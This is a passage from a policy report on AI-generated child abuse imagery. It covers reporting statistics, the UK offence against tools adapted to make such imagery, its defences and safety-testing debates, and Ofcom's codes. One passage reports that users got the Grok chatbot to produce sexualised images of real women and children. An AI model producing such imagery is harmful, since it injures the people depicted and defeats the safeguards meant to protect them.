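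The service received 1,894 submissions in 2025, and about one in five involved a suspected fake. Both submissions and actioned reports rose by at least half that year, so some of the increase in suspected fakes may come from more children knowing about the service or about the new option.

Even so, these reports have advantages over the hotline's counts, because each one involves a real child and they don't depend on where analysts search. They miss every child who doesn't know that an image exists, or who knows and tells nobody, so they give a minimum for the number of children affected. In early 2026, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, which is a stronger reason for concern than a percentage based on 13 videos.

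### The American reports

NCMEC, the American clearing house, publishes far larger numbers. According to its *Generative AI (GAI)*, the CyberTipline received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Companies submit almost all CyberTipline reports, and a report can be connected with AI even if no one made an AI image.

| NCMEC's generative-AI reports, 2025 | Approximate number |
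|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no information police could act on | 1,100,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate CSAM | 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
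| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |

Reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM were about 0.5% of the total. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts these together with reports of attempts to generate it and the 145,000 reports of altered or uploaded files, as 182,000 reports of "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. Its categories do not show in how many of these cases a user produced a new image.

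The Amazon reports misled people for months. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Bloomberg established in January 2026 that none of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated images. Amazon had scanned data intended for training its AI models and reported matches with known CSAM. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying it deliberately set a low threshold for a match, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". Many of the reports may therefore have involved no CSAM.

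Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, blamed both Amazon, which gave almost no detail, and NCMEC, whose form had one "Generative AI" box that companies ticked for different reasons. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed system, but that its data could only be as good as what companies chose to submit.

Pfefferkorn concluded that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated CSAM, but NCMEC's later breakdown does not support so strong a claim. Excluding Amazon's reports, the 2025 total was still about 400,000, roughly six times the figure for 2024, and it included many attempts to misuse AI tools. Better detection and changes in reporting could account for much of that rise, however. *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a similar warning from Childlight, a child safety institute that also wants separate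 categories for wholly synthetic images and altered pictures of real children.

NCMEC's closest equivalent to the IWF's file count is the number of files its staff label as AI-generated, which is much smaller than its report totals. Between January 2023 and December 2025 staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos this way, while the companies submitting them had flagged only about 11,000. Even if staff had labelled all 158,000 in 2025, they would be about 1.1% of the 14.6 million files that NCMEC labelled that year. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender had direct access to the child.

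## The UK offence aimed at tools that make abuse imagery

When the IWF began counting AI-generated CSAM, UK law already banned making, sharing or possessing it, but not owning an AI model adapted to produce it. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers pictures and stored data that a computer can convert into pictures. A model produces new pictures instead of storing particular ones, so police who found an adapted model with no images beside it had no obvious charge to bring. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) still described such models in May 2026 as "not currently illegal" and said offenders were selling them to each other at a significant profit.

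The IWF had pointed out this gap in October 2023 and asked for a new offence in July 2024. In February 2025 Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, announced one, and the government put it into the Crime and Policing Bill later that month. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, becoming the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The IWF's request concerned people who create such models or files, but the Act also makes it a crime to keep, supply or offer them.

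### What section 72 forbids

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as section 46A, for England and Wales. A person commits it by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images", or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. The Act calls these things CSA image-generators, and they include programs, information in electronic form and services. The offence can therefore cover a complete model, a small file that changes how another model behaves, or a website that sells access to one. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone made an image with the generator.

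In England and Wales, CSA images include prohibited images, such as drawings, as well as photographs and pseudo-photographs. The Scottish version of the offence, in section 74, leaves out prohibited images, although the factsheet gives the broader definition for the whole UK. A program adapted only to draw cartoons could therefore be a CSA image-generator in England and Wales but not in Scotland.

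The maximum sentence is five years, half the maximum for making an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph. Possessing a prohibited image carries up to three years, so in England a tool for drawing such images can bring a longer sentence than possessing them. Anyone sentenced to 12 months or more for the new offence goes on the sex offenders register. Courts can try UK nationals and UK companies for acts committed abroad. If a company commits the offence with the "consent or connivance" of a director or manager, that person is guilty too, but a director who was merely careless is not.

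The Act provides several ways out, which cover different acts.

| Ground | Acts covered | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The person received it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time | Possession | The accused |
| The person did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was | Possession, supply, offering to supply | The accused |
| The act was for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or for criminal proceedings | All | The accused |
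| The act was for the work of the intelligence agencies or Ofcom's online safety functions | All | The accused |
| An internet service stored a user's file without knowing what it was, and removed it or cut off access promptly on finding out | Storage | Not stated |

Neither defence based on ignorance applies to making or adapting a tool, presumably because anyone who makes a thing for a purpose knows what that purpose is. The last ground protects hosts more than the second protects individuals, because a host loses its protection only once it actually knows, whereas someone who downloads a file has to prove that there was no cause for suspicion. The Act defines "internet service provider" to include any service available over the internet, not just companies that sell connections.

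Section 75 extends the ban on manuals to advice on creating pseudo-photographs and prohibited images. Section 76 creates a separate possession offence for Scotland, with a maximum sentence of three years.

### Whether the offence is in force

Under section 255 of the Act, section 72 comes into force on a day that the Secretary of State sets by regulations, not at Royal Assent. The Department of Justice in Northern Ireland and the Scottish Ministers set the dates for their own versions, so the offence could begin at different times across the UK.

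Other parts of the Act began sooner. The Home Office announced in *Circular 004/2026* (2026) that certain provisions had come into force on 29 June. Section 83, which makes grooming an aggravating factor in sentencing for child sex offences, was due to start automatically after two months. The law firm DWF warned police forces in *Crime and Policing Act what police forces need to know now* that the Act was "not fully in force".

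In August 2026 the official text still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning it was not yet in force. Powell's *MOJ circular* summarised in November a Ministry of Justice circular announcing the start of four other sections, on child abduction and pornography. The official contents page, updated to 6 November, listed one commencement still to be added to the text, for section 242. Neither document is a full list of the sections in force, so section 72 may have come into force since August.

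### How far "made or adapted for use" reaches

English courts already know this phrase from the law on weapons. Since 1953 an offensive weapon has meant an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury", or one that the person carrying it intends to use that way. A flick knife is made for injury and a deliberately broken bottle is adapted for it, but a kitchen knife is an offensive weapon only if the carrier intends to injure someone with it. Section 72 uses only the first half of that definition. If courts read it the same way, whether it covers a tool will depend on why someone made or altered the tool, not on what its present owner hopes to do with it.

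On that reading, the simplest case is a model that an offender has adapted to produce CSAM. The person who adapted it is guilty, and so is anyone who sells it or knowingly keeps a copy.

Possessing an ordinary image model is legal even if someone misuses it, because nobody made or adapted the model to produce abuse imagery. The user who misuses it commits the older and more serious offence of making the image. The boundary may be hard to draw in practice. Since a "thing" includes information in electronic form, prosecutors could argue that even a saved prompt counts if someone wrote it to get such images out of a general model.

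The hardest case is a developer who openly releases a general model without safeguards, knowing that some people will abuse it. The developer probably commits no offence, even if the release was reckless, because foreseeing misuse is different from making something for that use. Parliament had a precedent for going further in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it a crime to supply a hacking tool "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit an offence, but section 72 contains nothing similar. How the developer trained and advertised the model could still show that its real purpose was to make abuse imagery.

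A site that unknowingly hosts an adapted model is protected from liability until it finds out, and must then act "promptly", a word the Act does not define. Section 72 does not require the site to look for such models and, taken alone, gives a cautious lawyer some reason to advise against looking. However, the Online Safety Act separately requires many services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content.

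A company safety tester who checks whether a general model can produce CSAM is not using a CSA image-generator, but a successful test makes an illegal image. Studying a model that an offender has adapted means possessing a CSA image-generator. The tester might argue that the work was for preventing crime, but would have to prove it in court after being charged, so this defence offers little reassurance to an employee deciding whether to run the test.

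### The testing defence and developers' duties

In November 2025 the government announced a way round this problem. According to the factsheet, the testing defence lets the Secretary of State permit "relevant organisations" to possess CSA image-generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what models can do to prevent future crime. Ministers named AI developers and the IWF among the likely testers. The defence protects nobody until a minister makes rules under it. The IWF needs it more than Ofcom does, because Ofcom has a named defence in section 72 and the IWF has none.

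The defence permits testing but does not require it. The IWF wants safety testing to be compulsory before a model's release, and the NSPCC made a similar demand when the government announced the defence. Ministers have instead used the factsheet to reassure the industry that "this offence will not criminalise AI developers". It describes the target as offenders who optimise models to produce CSAM. But the Act does not exempt developers, and a company that built a model for making abuse images would be as guilty as anyone else. The assurance holds for other developers only because the offence is limited to tools "made or adapted for use" in creating such images.

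The IWF argues that criminal law takes effect too late. By the time police find an adapted model, copies may be on thousands of computers, and the offence does not cover a general model that produces CSAM without adaptation. Compulsory testing would put the responsibility on the company best placed to fix the fault.

One objection to testing is that it examines a model as it is on the day of release. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, offenders can alter their own copies, and a pass would be weak evidence of what those copies can do. This is a good objection for openly released models, though a test could still catch those that can produce abuse imagery without alteration. It is much weaker for a service that runs on the company's own computers, where the developer can keep testing and fix the problems it finds.

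Cost and access are also concerns, particularly for small firms. Few organisations could lawfully do the testing, and if the queue were long, a compulsory test would delay every release. The government could limit the duty to models that pose a real risk and let approved outside bodies test for firms that can't. The IWF would be an obvious candidate, but it would then be campaigning for the duty, helping companies meet it, and taking subscriptions from some of the same companies.

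The civil-liberties objections to the offence itself are that a person can go to prison without making or viewing an illegal image, and that anyone who pleads ignorance has to prove it. "Prove" normally means showing that something is more likely than not, although the House of Lords indicated in a 2001 drugs case that courts can sometimes read the word as requiring only enough evidence to raise the issue. The government can fairly reply that the law on possessing indecent photographs already puts similar burdens on the accused, and that few people have an innocent reason to own a tool made to produce abuse imagery. That reply is less convincing for researchers who collect many models without knowing what each one does.

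The objection is strongest where the tool produces only obviously artificial pictures of invented children, since the evidence that those pictures cause harm is poor. American law differs from British law even on realistic images of invented children. In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) describes *United States v. Anderegg*, an October 2026 appeals court decision that the First Amendment protects private possession at home of AI-generated abuse images that depict no real person. The judge who wrote the decision invited the Supreme Court to revisit the 1969 and 2002 precedents behind it. Gullon-Scott argues that Britain has no real equivalent to that constitutional protection. The ruling concerns images, not tools, but an American version of section 72 would have to deal with it.

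### How much influence the IWF had

The government relied heavily on the IWF to justify the offence. Every figure that the factsheet lists as a key statistic on image-generators comes from the IWF, including the 26,385% rise in AI videos and the adapted models depicting 128 named victims. The case for widening the ban on manuals rests on guides that the IWF found in March and May 2023. For other measures in the same document, such as phone searches at the border, the Home Office used its own trials and police assessments.

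The factsheet's figures do not seem to have been checked closely. It repeats the IWF's severity comparison, including the labels that appear to be swapped. It also lists the same image and video counts as evidence about manuals, although they give no indication of how many manuals exist.

The most dramatic numbers, from the IWF's 2025 video count, cannot have caused the decision because they did not exist when Cooper announced the offence in February 2025. By then the IWF had published its two forum studies, its description of the legal gap and its request for a law. That sequence, together with the credit that the minister Jess Phillips later gave to the IWF and the NSPCC, makes it likely that the IWF influenced the decision, but does not show that it was decisive. Police leaders had been warning about AI imagery since 2023, the NSPCC had also campaigned, and the Home Office wrote a broader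 offence than the IWF had requested.

In January 2026, when the bill had been before Parliament for almost a year, there was an outcry after users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, got it to produce sexualised pictures of real women and children. The scandal put more pressure on ministers over nudifying tools, which come under separate offences. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on those offences, which are in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act.

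### Ofcom's new codes and the campaign in Europe

Ofcom's latest rules are aimed at the spread of the images rather than the tools, which section 72 covers. Ofcom announced the rules on 16 November 2026 in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, and Ian Murray, the online safety minister, laid them before Parliament the same day. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, explains that they extend hash matching for known CSAM to pornography services, among others. They also recommend that relevant services ban users who generate, share or upload CSAM, and use technology to detect CSAM that nobody has identified before.

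For AI imagery, the recommendation on unidentified material matters more than the extra hash matching, which misses newly generated pictures. Software that judges unfamiliar images can catch some of these, but it will also make mistakes that matching identical files would not. *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children*, from the trade publication Telecompaper, linked the tougher rules to the growth of CSAM made possible by AI.

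The rules are not yet in force. Parliament has 40 days to object, after which Ofcom may issue the codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later. The 40 days exclude any period when both Houses are adjourned for more than four days, so the Christmas recess will probably delay the start until about February 2027. The title of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026) also overstates the rules' legal effect, because the codes recommend measures. A provider may meet its duties under the Online Safety Act in another way, though following the codes is safer. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending this kind of detection to a wider range of harms.

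Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, said in the department's release that the IWF was proud its "evidence and insights helped shape these new codes". The IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* makes the same claim. Ministers were evidently happy to publish the claim. The IWF has long experience of hash matching, but it also supplies a hash list to its members, so a rule that more companies should match hashes is likely to increase demand for its services.

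The IWF is campaigning for an EU-wide ban. The European Parliament voted in June 2025 to make it a crime to use AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse offences, as part of a revised directive that also needs the agreement of national governments. In October 2026 the IWF was still urging the EU to act, citing its count of AI images for the first half of the year. Each member state would have to write the offence into its own criminal law before the directive's ban applied there.
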